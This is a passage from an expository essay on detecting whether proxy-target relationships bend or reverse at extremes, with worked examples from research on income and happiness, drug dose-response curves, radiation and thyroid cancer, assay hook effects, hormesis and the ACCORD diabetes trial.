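A reversal is much harder to detect from the slope among the extreme cases alone, as a two-lines test with a breakpoint at +3 SD would have to do. These cases have similar proxy values, with an SD of only 0.27, so their slope is hard to estimate. If the slope beyond +3 SD were −0.5, showing that it is negative would take about 330 such cases, which would require randomly sampling roughly 250,000 people.

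### Designs that do better

Researchers can reduce these numbers by sampling extremes. If the proxy is cheap to measure and the target is expensive, they can screen 18,000 people on the proxy, then measure the target only for the 24 beyond +3 SD and for enough ordinary people to establish the line. With more extreme cases, chance or a few odd individuals are much less likely to explain a drop. But a ceiling, unreliable proxy values, or a high rate of illness among extreme cases would affect a larger sample just as much.

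Selection into the sample must depend only on the proxy. National Basketball Association teams choose players for skill as well as height, so a scout who studies only those players may find a weaker or even reversed slope, as with the elite performers.

Measuring the proxy a second time, with independent error, can show whether unreliable proxy values explain the drop. In the scanner example, applicants who scored 6 have an average ability of 0.34, but the line for proper scans predicts 3. If their scores on a second scan also average about 0.34, bad scans explain the shortfall. If they average about 3, the first scores were as reliable as usual, so something else must have lowered the applicants' ability relative to their scores. The second measurement doesn't help if it repeats the first one's error, as it would if applicants had learned test tricks. Ruling out a ceiling requires a better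 measurement of the target.

*Assigning extreme values at random* removes differences between the cases with high proxy values and those without. The bus company, which had only charged between $1 and $2, could charge $8 on a few randomly chosen days. If it picked the days itself, it might pick quiet ones and wrongly attribute the low takings to the fare. A trial at $8 could also be much shorter than the roughly 250 days needed to detect the curve at $1.50. At $8, the straight line is wrong by 21 times the SD of daily takings, so even one day would be convincing.

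Randomized trials use the same method to study drug doses. The method works only for proxies that someone can set, which excludes height, and the measure of the target can still have a ceiling. It also measures the effect of raising the proxy, which can differ from how useful the proxy is for selection. If the university added marks to randomly chosen applicants' scores, the extra marks would be unrelated to ability at any score, but the original scores would still help it choose able students.

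## Income and well-being

According to a popular claim, money stops making people happier once they earn about $75,000 a year. Income is the proxy and well-being is the target. If the claim is right, the richest people are not the happiest because well-being stops rising with income above that level. Even if it is wrong, they may not be the happiest, because income is only loosely related to well-being at any level. Researchers have debated the claim since 2010, several times using the same data.

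The studies measure two kinds of well-being. *Emotional well-being* is how good or bad people feel from moment to moment or day to day, and *life evaluation* is how they rate their lives when they stop to think about them. Most studies use the logarithm of household income, so a straight line means that every doubling of income goes with the same difference in well-being, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $200,000 to $400,000.

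### A plateau in the Gallup survey

The figure of $75,000 comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010), which analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009. People answered yes or no when interviewers asked whether they had felt certain emotions during much of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers about happiness, enjoyment and smiling into a score for positive feelings, and those about worry and sadness into a score for negative ones. For life evaluation, people placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best).

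The evidence for a plateau comes from the three highest income groups:

| Measure | Change from $60,000–90,000 to $90,000–120,000 | Change from $90,000–120,000 to above $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | +0.8 percentage points | +0.35 points (not significant) |
| Worry and sadness | −1.3 points | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Ladder | +0.23 steps | +0.23 steps |

Emotional well-being did not differ significantly between the top two income groups, so Kahneman and Deaton inferred that it stops improving somewhere in the third-highest group. The well-known figure of $75,000 is the middle of that group's range. Life evaluation continued to rise with income.

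Beyond a certain income, more money may no longer help people do what matters most to how they feel, such as spending time with people they like and avoiding pain. The pleasures that money buys may also have drawbacks that cancel them out.

The flattening is unlikely to be due to chance, because each of these groups contained at least 40,000 people. If the typical income in the top group was about $170,000, a straight line in log income through the two groups below it would predict a further gain of 1.2 points in positive feelings. The actual gain was 0.35 points, with a standard error of 0.18. The relationship between income and these answers did change at high incomes, but the reason could be the feelings themselves or the way the survey recorded them.

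### A straight line in the phone reports

Giving people more possible answers changed the result. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used a smartphone app to ask people at random moments, "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The data set contains 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, and Killingsworth analyzed each person's average.

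Average well-being rose in an almost perfectly straight line with log income. The slope was 0.109 SD per unit of log income up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that, so a doubling of income went with a gain of about 0.08 SD in both ranges. Well-being showed no sign of a plateau at $75,000.

The users of a happiness app are not a random sample of Americans. Killingsworth argues that the result should still generalize, because the users' incomes closely match census figures and their life satisfaction rises with income as it does in representative surveys. The main analysis also left out people who were not working or had household incomes below $10,000. When they were included, the slope was 0.076 up to $80,000 and 0.101 above it, even further from a plateau.

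Comparing the slopes on either side of $80,000 is a good test for a plateau that starts near $80,000, but a poor one for a plateau that starts much higher. The slope above $80,000 mostly describes people with incomes between $80,000 and $200,000, because 91% of the participants had incomes below $200,000 and only 1.2% had more than $500,000.

### An unhappy minority and a ceiling

Killingsworth and Kahneman then tried to settle their disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalyzed the phone reports, looking at the whole distribution of happiness at each income instead of only the average. They used quantile regression, with separate slopes below and above $100,000. They took that threshold from Gallup and adjusted it for inflation, so they had not searched the phone data for it.

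The table converts their slopes for the less happy part of the distribution into points gained per doubling of income, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Percentile of happiness | Gain per doubling up to $100,000 | Gain per doubling above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 15th | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 25th | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 35th | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Among the least happy 15% to 20%, happiness rises with income up to $100,000 and then almost stops. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that a high income does not relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement, heartbreak and clinical depression. Near the middle of the happiness distribution, the line relating happiness to income is roughly straight. At the 85th percentile, it gets steeper above $100,000.

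The flattening is better established than the acceleration. The p-value is 0.0002 for the flattening at the 15th percentile and 0.023 for the acceleration at the 85th. Slopes were compared at five percentiles, and a standard correction for five tests raises these p-values to 0.001 and about 0.12.

The two bends roughly cancel out, so they don't show up in the average. In these data the slope is constant but the spread is not, so someone who knew only the average would misjudge how many high earners are miserable.

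The reanalysis also explains why the Gallup questions measured unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. At high incomes, people averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings and 81% for the absence of worry and sadness, and most had no room to score higher. By contrast, only 5.5% of the phone responses were at the top of the scale. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the Gallup questions to a cognitive test that nearly all healthy elderly people pass, which measures dementia but can't distinguish a clever person from an average one.

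The ceiling alone does not explain the plateau. Suppose that everyone's happiness rises equally with each doubling of income, and that people answer yes whenever their day was good enough. The curve then bends, as the students' pass rates did, but only slightly at 89%. On the same assumptions as before, the expected gain in the top group falls from 1.2 points to about 1.1, still far above the actual 0.35. The plateau in the Gallup answers therefore seems to need both parts of the explanation. Unhappy people stop getting happier at incomes of about $100,000, and the questions could not register the continuing gains of everyone else.

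A mixture of people with different but constant slopes could in principle produce the same changes in spread. Killingsworth asked participants how important money was to them. The slope was 0.149 for people one SD above average on that question and 0.035 for people one SD below. Low earners were happier if they thought money unimportant, and high earners if they thought it important. The lines for the two groups cross, so pooling them makes happiness more spread out at both ends of the income range than in the middle. That matches the direction of the bends, but the difference in slope is much too small to explain the size of the bends. At four or five times the income where the lines cross, it would increase the SD of happiness by less than half a percent.

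### The same data with other thresholds

The joint paper's subtitle calls the conflict "resolved", but two later papers got different answers from the same 33,391 averages. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, kept the model of two straight lines but estimated the income threshold between them from the data. The best-fitting threshold was between the income bands centred on $175,000 and $250,000, at about $200,000. Above it, the line was flat at every percentile Bennedsen examined, not only for unhappy people.

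This model lets well-being jump at the $200,000 threshold. A flat line fits the high earners well only if it starts above the point where the rising line ends, so the model implies that people just above $200,000 are happier than people just below it, and that more money makes no difference after that. Derlin and colleagues object that nothing known about life at $200,000 would explain such a jump. When they required the two lines to meet, the slope above $200,000 was 0.090 and clearly positive (p = 0.008).

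They also tried other thresholds, still without a jump. The last column adds the approximate 95% confidence interval that follows from their standard errors.

| Threshold | Slope below | Slope above | 95% interval for the slope above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| $200,000 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| $300,000 | 0.118 | 0.021 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| $500,000 | 0.117 | −0.276 | −0.71 to 0.16 |

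The interval excludes zero for the thresholds of $100,000 and $200,000, so average well-being does not go flat at either income if the lines have to meet. The interval includes zero for $300,000 and $500,000, but in every row it also includes the slope below the threshold. A complete plateau and an unchanged line fit the data above $300,000 about equally well.

In the model without a jump, the best-fitting threshold is $500,000, above which the slope appears to turn negative. (An appendix column headed $400,000 has the same estimates, but its standard error fits a kink at $500,000, so the heading is probably a mistake.) This result rests on only about 400 people. The data set puts everyone above $500,000 into one band and assigns them all an income of $625,000, although some may earn many millions. The apparent downturn reflects their average well-being, which is 0.09 SD below the line extended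 from lower incomes, with a standard error of 0.05.

Derlin and colleagues find the change in slope significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.082), and that p-value is not adjusted for the search for the best threshold. With a threshold of $500,000, they also find a reversal at the 15th percentile (p = 0.027). It amounts to about two points out of 100 between $500,000 and $625,000. They find no evidence of any change at the 70th and 85th percentiles.

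They conclude that the location of the plateau depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and they do not claim to have found it. They also doubt that the true relationship consists of two straight lines. Bennedsen is similarly cautious and adds that grouping incomes into bands may bias the results. The phone data therefore give good evidence against a plateau in average well-being at $75,000 or $100,000, weaker evidence against one at $200,000, and almost no evidence for or against one above $300,000.

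### Why the richest are rarely the happiest

A plateau, if there is one, explains little of why the richest people are not the happiest. The correlation between log income and average happiness in the phone data is only 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The median person at $250,000 is about five points happier, out of 100, than the median person at $15,000. In the Gallup data, Kahneman and Deaton found that a roughly fourfold difference in income affected the day's feelings less than a third as much as a headache did.

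If the bivariate normal model holds, someone at +3 SD in log income should average

0.09 × 3 = +0.27 SD

in happiness. Judging from the quartiles of income in the sample, +3 SD is about $1 million a year. A person with that income would be happier than a person with the median income of $85,000 only 58% of the time. The richest of ten randomly chosen people would have about a one-in-eight chance of also being the happiest, compared with one in ten if income and happiness were unrelated.

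All of this assumes a straight line with no plateau. Suppose instead that happiness stops rising at +2 SD, about $445,000. The millionaire's expected happiness then falls from +0.27 to +0.18 SD, and the chance of being happier than the median earner falls from 58% to 55%. Nobody could notice this difference by observing rich people. In an early study of very wealthy Americans, Diener (1985) similarly argued that anecdotes about individuals reveal little about what money does, because so many other things affect happiness.

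The same weak correlation makes a plateau hard to detect statistically. People beyond +2 SD in log income average +2.37 SD. If happiness went flat at +2 SD, they would on average be 0.09 × 0.37 = 0.034 SD below the extended line. The number of such people needed for an 80% chance of detecting that shortfall is

n = (2.80 × 0.996 / 0.034)² ≈ 6,900,

where 0.996 is the residual SD. Only 2.3% of people are beyond +2 SD, so finding 6,900 of them at random would take a sample of about 300,000.

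The phone study should contain about 760 such people. Their average happiness would have a standard error of 0.036 SD, slightly more than the shortfall, so the study would have had about a 15% chance of detecting a complete plateau at $445,000. The 1.7 million reports do not help much, because they make each person's average more precise without adding rich people. The Gallup survey had enough people, but it put everyone above $120,000 into one group and used questions on which the top score was easy to reach. A better study would recruit several thousand people with very high incomes and ask them the same questions as everyone else.

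### Life evaluation and the very rich

Life evaluation is more closely related to income than feelings are. In the phone study, life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.17 with log income. At that correlation, people 3 SD above the mean in log income would average only about 0.5 SD above the mean in life satisfaction, but a plateau should be easier to detect than one in feelings.

In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) looked in several large international surveys for an income above which well-being stops rising, and found none. In 98 countries, they compared the slope of well-being against log income for households above and below $15,000 a year. It was steeper among the richer households in 61 countries and less steep in 37. Across 155 countries, average life evaluation also rose more steeply with log GDP per person among countries above $15,000 than among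 those below. This is strong evidence against the claim they were testing, that money stops mattering once people have met their basic needs. But a threshold of $15,000 is far too low to test whether money stops mattering to the rich.

An American Gallup poll from December 2007 had an unusually high top income category. All eight respondents with incomes above $500,000 described themselves as very happy, compared with 70% of those between $150,000 and $250,000. But with only eight people, all of them would say so about 6% of the time even if the true share were 70% in both groups.

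Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted flexible curves to global Gallup data and found that life evaluation stops rising at about $95,000, and feelings stop improving at $60,000 to $75,000. In some regions, life evaluation was lower beyond that point. In Northern America, it was 7.98 out of 10 at the turning point of $105,000 and averaged 7.79 among the 1,828 people with higher incomes.

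The total income needed to reach these thresholds rises with household size, because Jebb and colleagues divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it to allow for shared costs. A threshold of $105,000 for someone living alone is therefore $210,000 for a family of four. Kahneman and Deaton did not adjust for household size, so their finding that life evaluation still rises above $120,000 need not conflict with a turning point at $105,000 on the adjusted scale.

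The p-value of less than 0.001 overstates the evidence for the decline. The reported test statistic is what results from treating 7.98 as exact, but 7.98 is an estimate, read off a fitted curve at a point chosen because the curve stops rising there. If the curve is slightly too high at that point by chance, scores at higher incomes will seem to have declined. Jebb and colleagues also chose how flexible each curve should be by looking at plots of the results, and the p-value is not adjusted for that choice either. Their results for feelings come from yes/no questions like those in the earlier Gallup survey, with the same ceiling. In Northern America, positive feelings averaged 0.88 out of 1 both at the turning point and beyond it.

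Killingsworth has since tried to extend the curve by comparing people in the phone study with much richer people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, the richer people came from two earlier studies, one of millionaires from around the world and one of people on the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans. Their average life satisfaction was between 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 and just above 4 for people with low incomes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024).

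A rough calculation suggests that these figures fit an unbroken line. If the low earners made about $20,000 and scored 4.1, life satisfaction rises by about 0.3 points per unit of log income. The line reaches 5.5 at an income of about $2 million and 6 at about $9 million. According to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, everyone in the Forbes sample was worth over $125 million. A 4% return on $125 million would be $5 million a year.

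The comparison is still much weaker than a single survey covering the whole range. Diener studied the 49 people in the Forbes sample, drawn from the 1983 list, decades before Killingsworth's participants used the app. The richer groups reported their wealth instead of their income, and nobody asked them about their feelings from moment to moment. Rich people who answer a questionnaire about happiness may also be more content than those who ignore it. The data are evidence against a plateau in life satisfaction at around $100,000, but they include too few rich people, and the samples differ too much, to reveal a modest bend at $1 million.

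### Diminishing returns per dollar

If well-being rises in a straight line with log income, an extra dollar matters less the more someone already has, at every income. People often mistake this for a plateau. With the slope from the phone data, the difference between $20,000 and $30,000 goes with a gain of 0.046 SD, and the difference between $200,000 and $210,000 with a gain of 0.006 SD. The second gain is about one eighth of the first, although the slope in log income is the same.

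When income is plotted in dollars, the curve rises steeply and then looks almost flat. Stevenson and Wolfers think that many claims of a plateau came from a quick look at such graphs. A true plateau is flat on both a dollar scale and a log scale, as Kahneman and Deaton point out about the one they reported. Whether the log line continues or flattens matters a lot to anyone who compares proportional gains. If it continues, going from $500,000 to $1 million adds as much happiness as going from $25,000 to $50,000. It matters much less to anyone distributing a fixed sum of money, because either way a dollar does far more good for people with low incomes.

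### Comparing people and giving them money

All these surveys compare different people at different incomes, so they do not measure what happens to people who receive more money. Even if happiness rises in a straight line with income across these people, the effect of extra money on happiness need not follow a straight line. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, and poor health can reduce both income and happiness.

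Killingsworth found that most of the association remained after controlling for age, gender, marriage and education. People's sense of control over their lives could account for 74% of the association. This could be because money gives people control and control makes them happier, or because people who feel in control tend to earn more and be happier for other reasons. People with higher incomes were also more likely to say they had too little time, and the association between income and happiness was steeper among people who were equally short of time. If earning more takes up time, a raise that brings longer hours could increase happiness less than the same raise without them.

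Lottery wins are closer to an experiment, because chance decides who gets the money. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study by Gardner and Oswald of 137 winners, who won an average of about $200,000. The winners were under more mental stress in the year of the win than people who won little or nothing, but slightly better off psychologically after two years. The group is too small to show the shape of the curve, and a single windfall may differ from a permanently higher income. Kahneman and Deaton add that people adapt to what they have, so the pleasure of a raise is likely to be temporary, and larger than the lasting difference in well-being between two people whose incomes differ by the same amount.

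### More than one kind of happiness

Another reason the richest people may not be "the happiest" is that different people score highest on different measures of happiness. In the phone study, feelings and life satisfaction correlated at 0.61. In a normal model, people at +3 SD in life satisfaction would therefore average only about +1.8 SD in how they feel from moment to moment.

Whether Americans are among the happiest people in the world also depends on which measure is used. Kahneman and Deaton report that, among about 150 countries, the United States ranked ninth on the ladder of life evaluation and fifth for happiness on the previous day, but only 33rd for smiling. It had the 89th-lowest level of worry and the fifth-highest level of stress.

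Measures of happiness may disagree because each is a noisy proxy for one true quantity, or because there is no such quantity. People learn the word "happiness" from ordinary cases, in which feeling good, being satisfied with life and being free of worry mostly go together. Those cases don't settle how much each component should count, because almost any weighting leads to the same judgment about them. Two people can therefore agree about how happy nearly everyone they know is, but have slightly different concepts of happiness and so disagree about extreme cases.

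Suppose one person defines happiness as 80% life satisfaction and 20% momentary feeling, and another person does the reverse. With a correlation of 0.61 between the two components, the two versions of happiness correlate at 0.84. The two people would agree about which of two random strangers is happier 82% of the time, and more often when the strangers differ greatly. But they would usually choose different people as the happiest of a hundred strangers.

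More data on the rich would not settle that disagreement. A larger survey could show whether the lines for momentary feelings and life satisfaction each bend at $500,000, but if only one did, whether happiness itself levels off would still depend on how much weight each component deserves.

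## Dose and response

Researchers often assign people or animals different doses at random, which they cannot do with the lifetime incomes of thousands of people. The dose is the proxy and the response is the target. Random assignment makes it much easier to tell whether the relationship between the two changes at the extremes.

Selecting the highest scorers favors those whose scores were raised by error. Assigning doses at random avoids this problem because patients on a high dose are then, on average, as healthy and as lucky as those on a low dose, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. If the high-dose group does worse by more than chance would explain, the extra dose caused the difference.

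The same comparison can mislead when doctors choose the doses. Suppose each tablet of a painkiller relieves one point of pain on a ten-point scale. Doctors give one tablet to patients whose pain is at 3 and four tablets to patients at 8. The first group ends up at 2 and the second at 4, so the higher dose seems to do harm. If a coin toss decides the dose instead, both groups start at the same average, say 5.5, and end at 4.5 with one tablet and 1.5 with four.

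Random assignment does not improve the measurement of the response, and it lets researchers estimate only the effect of what they assigned. If they assign a treatment meant to lower blood glucose, they learn the effect of the treatment, which may differ from the effect of lower glucose.

### Saturation at the receptor

Many drugs and hormones act by binding to *receptors*, proteins that trigger a response in the cell. Molecules constantly attach to receptors and come off again. The rate of attachment is a × dose × (share of receptors free), and the rate of detachment is b × (share occupied), where a and b are constants. The two rates balance when

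share occupied = dose / (dose + b/a).

If the response is proportional to the share of receptors occupied, then

response = Emax × dose / (dose + ED50),

where Emax is the maximum response and ED50, which equals b/a, is the dose that produces half of it. According to *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, responses to hormones often follow a curve of this form.

| Dose, in multiples of ED50 | Response, as a share of the maximum | Straight line through the lowest doses |
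|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 900% |
| 99 | 99% | 9,900% |

Someone who had tested only doses up to a tenth of the ED50 would see an almost straight line, and extending that line to higher doses would soon predict impossible responses. The same law holds at every dose, so the error comes from model insufficiency rather than a change in regime. Raising the dose elevenfold, from 9 to 99 times the ED50, adds only nine percentage points to the response, but the response never falls.

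Extrapolating downward also fails. Someone who tested only the highest dose in the table and drew a straight line from that result to zero would predict a 1% response at the ED50, where the true response is 50%.

### A second action that overtakes the first

A response can fall if the substance also does something harmful. Suppose a drug's benefit follows the Emax equation with an ED50 of 1 mg. The drug also binds weakly to a second receptor, where it does harm with an ED50 of 100 mg, and the maximum harm is as large as the maximum benefit. The net effect is

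dose/(dose + 1) − dose/(dose + 100),

which is 49% of the maximum benefit at 1 mg, peaks at 82% at 10 mg, and is back to 49% at 100 mg. At 1,000 mg only 9% is left.

The patient's health gets worse above 10 mg, so the target itself falls and the instrument is working correctly. The mechanisms of benefit and harm do not change. Both operate at every dose, and neither curve, taken alone, ever turns down. The harm is too small to notice at low doses, and at 1 mg it is 1% of its maximum.

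In other cases the dose changes the mechanism itself. *Human infertility*, a review of chemicals that interfere with hormones, attributes some curves that change direction to overlapping pathways like those of the imaginary drug, but it also lists feedback loops and *down-regulation*, in which cells exposed to a lot of a hormone reduce their number of receptors. A dose that would have filled half of the original receptors then acts on a smaller number, so the old curve no longer applies.

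### Radiation that kills the cells it damages

Radiation can cause cancer by damaging a cell's DNA, but a cell that dies of the damage cannot become a cancer. If each unit of dose damages the same number of cells, and a constant fraction of the remaining cells dies with each unit, then

cancer risk from radiation = c × dose × e^(−dose/k),

where c is a constant. The risk peaks when the dose equals k. With k at 25 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation), the risk at 5 Gy is 45% of the peak and the risk at 60 Gy is 59% of it. In this model the cancer rate really falls beyond the peak. Cell killing occurs at every dose, but only at high doses does it outweigh the additional DNA damage.

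The relationship between radiation dose and thyroid cancer risk seems to change at high doses. According to *Radiation exposure and thyroid cancer*, the risk rises linearly up to 20–29 Gy, where the odds of thyroid cancer are 9.8 times those of unexposed people (interval 3.2 to 34.8). Above 30 Gy the risk is lower, but still higher than in unexposed people.

Most other organs do not show this pattern. *Possible Mechanisms of Subsequent Neoplasia Development in Childhood Cancer Survivors* describes an analysis of 28 studies of people who developed a second cancer after radiotherapy. Only thyroid cancer showed a downturn in risk, although some of the doses exceeded 60 Gy. One explanation is that surviving stem cells multiply to replace the dead ones. If some of the surviving cells carry dangerous mutations, their descendants do too, so regrowth can replace the mutated cells that radiation killed.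 Risk could keep rising, level off or fall depending on the balance between killing and regrowth, and *Site-specific dose-response relationships for cancer induction* describes all three as possible at radiotherapy doses.

Nobody assigned these doses at random, and researchers often have to estimate them afterwards. *Impact of Uncertainties in Exposure Assessment on Estimates of Thyroid Cancer Risk* reports that in studies of children in Belarus exposed to Chernobyl fallout, the curve turned downward above about 5 Gy, compared with 20 Gy or more for radiation from outside the body. Cell killing might work differently for the two kinds of exposure. Alternatively, the children with the highest estimated doses may include many whose doses researchers overestimated, which would flatten the curve as the misread answer sheets did.

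The bend also matters at low doses. In Ukrainian children, risk rose less steeply at higher doses, though the evidence for this was weak (p of about 0.10). A straight-line fit put the added risk per gray at 5.8 times the children's baseline risk. Allowing for the bend raised the estimate at low doses to 9.7 times.

### A reading that falls while the hormone rises

The *hook effect* is a reversal that exists only in the instrument. Laboratories measure many hormones with a sandwich assay, in which capture antibodies fixed to a surface bind one part of the hormone molecule and signal antibodies bind another. The laboratory then washes away the liquid and measures the signal from the complete sandwiches left on the surface. *Interpretation of common endocrine laboratory tests* explains that a very large amount of hormone saturates both kinds of antibody separately, so few complete sandwiches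 form.

Suppose a test has 1,000 capture antibodies and 1,000 signal antibodies. A sample with 100 hormone molecules forms about 100 sandwiches. A sample with 10,000 molecules fills every capture antibody, but only one hormone molecule in ten carries a signal antibody, so it also forms about 100 sandwiches and gives the same reading. Diluting the stronger sample a hundredfold leaves 100 molecules, which form about 100 sandwiches, and multiplying by 100 gives the correct count of about 10,000.

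This has happened with prolactin, a hormone that some pituitary tumours produce in huge amounts. *Usefulness of prolactin levels in predicting the etiology of hyperprolactinemia* reports a patient with a tumour 6.4 cm across and a reading of only 91 ng/mL, which was within the range of 51 to 525 found in patients with very small tumours. After a hundredfold dilution, the corrected level was 22,600. The *Chinese consensus on the diagnosis and treatment of prolactinomas (2025 edition)* cites a review of 61 such patients, whose levels averaged 108 ng/mL before dilution and 38,527 after. It adds that the effect is uncommon with modern assays, but recommends diluting the sample when a patient has a large tumour and symptoms of high prolactin but a normal or only slightly raised reading.

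Random assignment would not prevent this error. If researchers randomly assigned people to different doses of a hormone and measured its level with such a test, the highest-dose group could have lower readings even though every patient in it had more of the hormone.

### When the unfamiliar extreme is the low one

Toxicologists usually need high doses to see harm in a manageable number of animals. They then estimate the effects of the much lower doses that people encounter, but the relationship between dose and harm might change below the range they observed.

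*Hormesis* is the idea that a substance harmful at high doses often has a stimulating or beneficial effect at low ones. Its best-known proponent is the toxicologist Edward Calabrese. A review titled *Hormesis* reports that, in more than ten thousand hormetic dose responses, the peak response was usually only 30–60% above that of untreated controls. The stimulation can be direct or result from the body overcompensating for an initial disturbance. Researchers selected these cases because they showed the pattern, so their number is not evidence of how common it is.

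Calabrese and colleagues estimated that frequency at 37%, while a critic, Paul Mushak, put it at 11%. In a reply also titled *Hormesis*, Calabrese (2010) says that Mushak used the wrong denominator. Calabrese's team had first selected the 668 dose responses that met preset entry criteria, then judged them by further criteria, including hypothesis tests.

Strict criteria are essential because chance easily produces the pattern. Suppose an experiment has a control group and four equally large groups on doses too low to have any effect. Each of the five groups is equally likely to have the highest average, so in four experiments out of five at least one low-dose group will average higher than the control. If higher doses are harmful, the whole curve then looks hormetic. A true peak 30% above the control is also hard to confirm when individual animals vary a lot.

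Even when a low dose really does stimulate a response, the effect may not be beneficial. *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* criticises proponents for describing hormesis as an adaptive response without considering the underlying mechanisms enough. Faster growth, for example, is good in a healthy seedling but bad in a tumour. A low dose could also help one organ and harm another, so a decrease in one kind of damage would not show that the dose is safe.

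The dispute over hormone-disrupting chemicals is about the opposite danger, that low doses do harm that doesn't show up in tests at high doses. Laura Vandenberg and colleagues argued in 2012 that these chemicals can have *non-monotonic* dose responses, in which the curve changes direction. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* describes an experiment on DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. In the brains of newborn male rats, a high dose raised the activity of aromatase, an enzyme that makes oestrogen. A dose 100 times lower had no apparent effect. Toxicologists normally use a dose with no apparent effect to calculate what is safe for people, but in this experiment a dose another 37 times lower reduced the enzyme's activity.

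The same article reports an upside-down U-shaped response in rat cells exposed to bisphenol A, another chemical used in plastics. The strongest response came at concentrations below those commonly found in human blood. The experimenter controls the doses that cells in a dish receive, so differences in health or diet cannot explain such a curve. Biologists also have plausible mechanisms for it, such as feedback and down-regulation.

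Critics mostly question whether such curves matter for human health. The German Society of Toxicology's position paper *Toxicology* reports that many scientists expect thresholds below which hormone-active substances do no harm. They point out that most of these chemicals are much weaker than natural hormones and that people are exposed to very little of them. They also cite diethylstilbestrol, a potent and unusually well-studied synthetic oestrogen whose harms in animals and people fit ordinary dose-related effects.

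Birnbaum (2012), then director of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, wrote in *Environmental Chemicals* that studies of human populations suggest low doses may be unsafe. Those studies are observational, while the experiments with random assignment mostly measure enzymes, cells or organs in animals. This evidence gives good reason to test low doses directly instead of extrapolating from high ones. To show that the curve for human harm changes direction, researchers would also have to link the changes measured in animals to disease and reproduce them in other laboratories.

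### ACCORD: a reversal in a randomized trial

People with type 2 diabetes have too much glucose in their blood. Doctors track it with *glycated haemoglobin* (HbA1c), which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. In observational studies, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 12–14% higher risk of death. Lowering HbA1c toward the normal range therefore seemed likely to save lives.

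The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) compared two HbA1c targets in 10,251 patients who had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. Their average age was 62, and their median HbA1c at the start was 8.1%. The researchers randomly assigned 5,128 of them to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0%, and 5,123 to standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0–7.9%. The groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%.

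*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.46), which amounts to one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years. The trend in the observational studies would have predicted a rate about 12–13% lower than in the standard group, or roughly 177 deaths in the intensive group.

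Chance could explain the increase, though this is not very likely. The p-value was 0.04, not adjusted for the safety committee's reviews of the results about every six months. Trials stopped early because of a bad result also tend to overestimate its size, and the intensive treatment in this one ended 17 months early. After five years, 7.6% of the intensive group and 6.4% of the standard group had died, according to NEJM Clinician. After nine years, deaths from all causes no longer differed clearly, but the rate of cardiovascular deaths was still 20% higher in the intensive group, according to HealthDay.

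The failed prediction doesn't by itself show a U-shaped curve for glucose, because a trial with two groups compares only two points and cannot locate a peak or a trough. ACCORD also randomized the treatment strategy, not the glucose level. The intensive group took more drugs of every class than the standard group and had its doses changed more than twice as often. It gained 3.5 kg in three years, compared with 0.4 kg in the standard group, and its HbA1c fell by 1.4 percentage points in the first four months, compared with 0.6. Gerstein and colleagues name the low level, the speed of the fall, the drugs and their interactions as possible causes, and note that they did not design the trial to separate these causes.

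Another trial, ADVANCE, makes it less likely that the level itself was to blame. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that the trial's 11,140 patients reached a median HbA1c of 6.4% with intensive treatment and 7.0% with standard treatment, and that deaths were 7% lower in the intensive group, though not significantly. The intensive groups in the two trials therefore reached the same HbA1c but had different results. However, the ADVANCE patients had started at 7.2%, so they needed a much smaller reduction. Only 2.7% of the intensive group had severe *hypoglycaemia* (dangerously low blood glucose), compared with 16.2% in ACCORD.

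Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010) conclude in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* that severe hypoglycaemia, an obvious way the treatment could kill, does not seem to account for the difference in deaths. Among patients who never had an episode that required help, 4.7% of the intensive group died, compared with 3.6% of the standard group.

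Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, looked at the HbA1c that individual patients reached. In the intensive group, the death rate rose by 66% for each additional percentage point of HbA1c. Intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only for patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. Riddle and colleagues conclude that low HbA1c, the aim of intensive treatment, is unlikely to be the main cause of the excess deaths.

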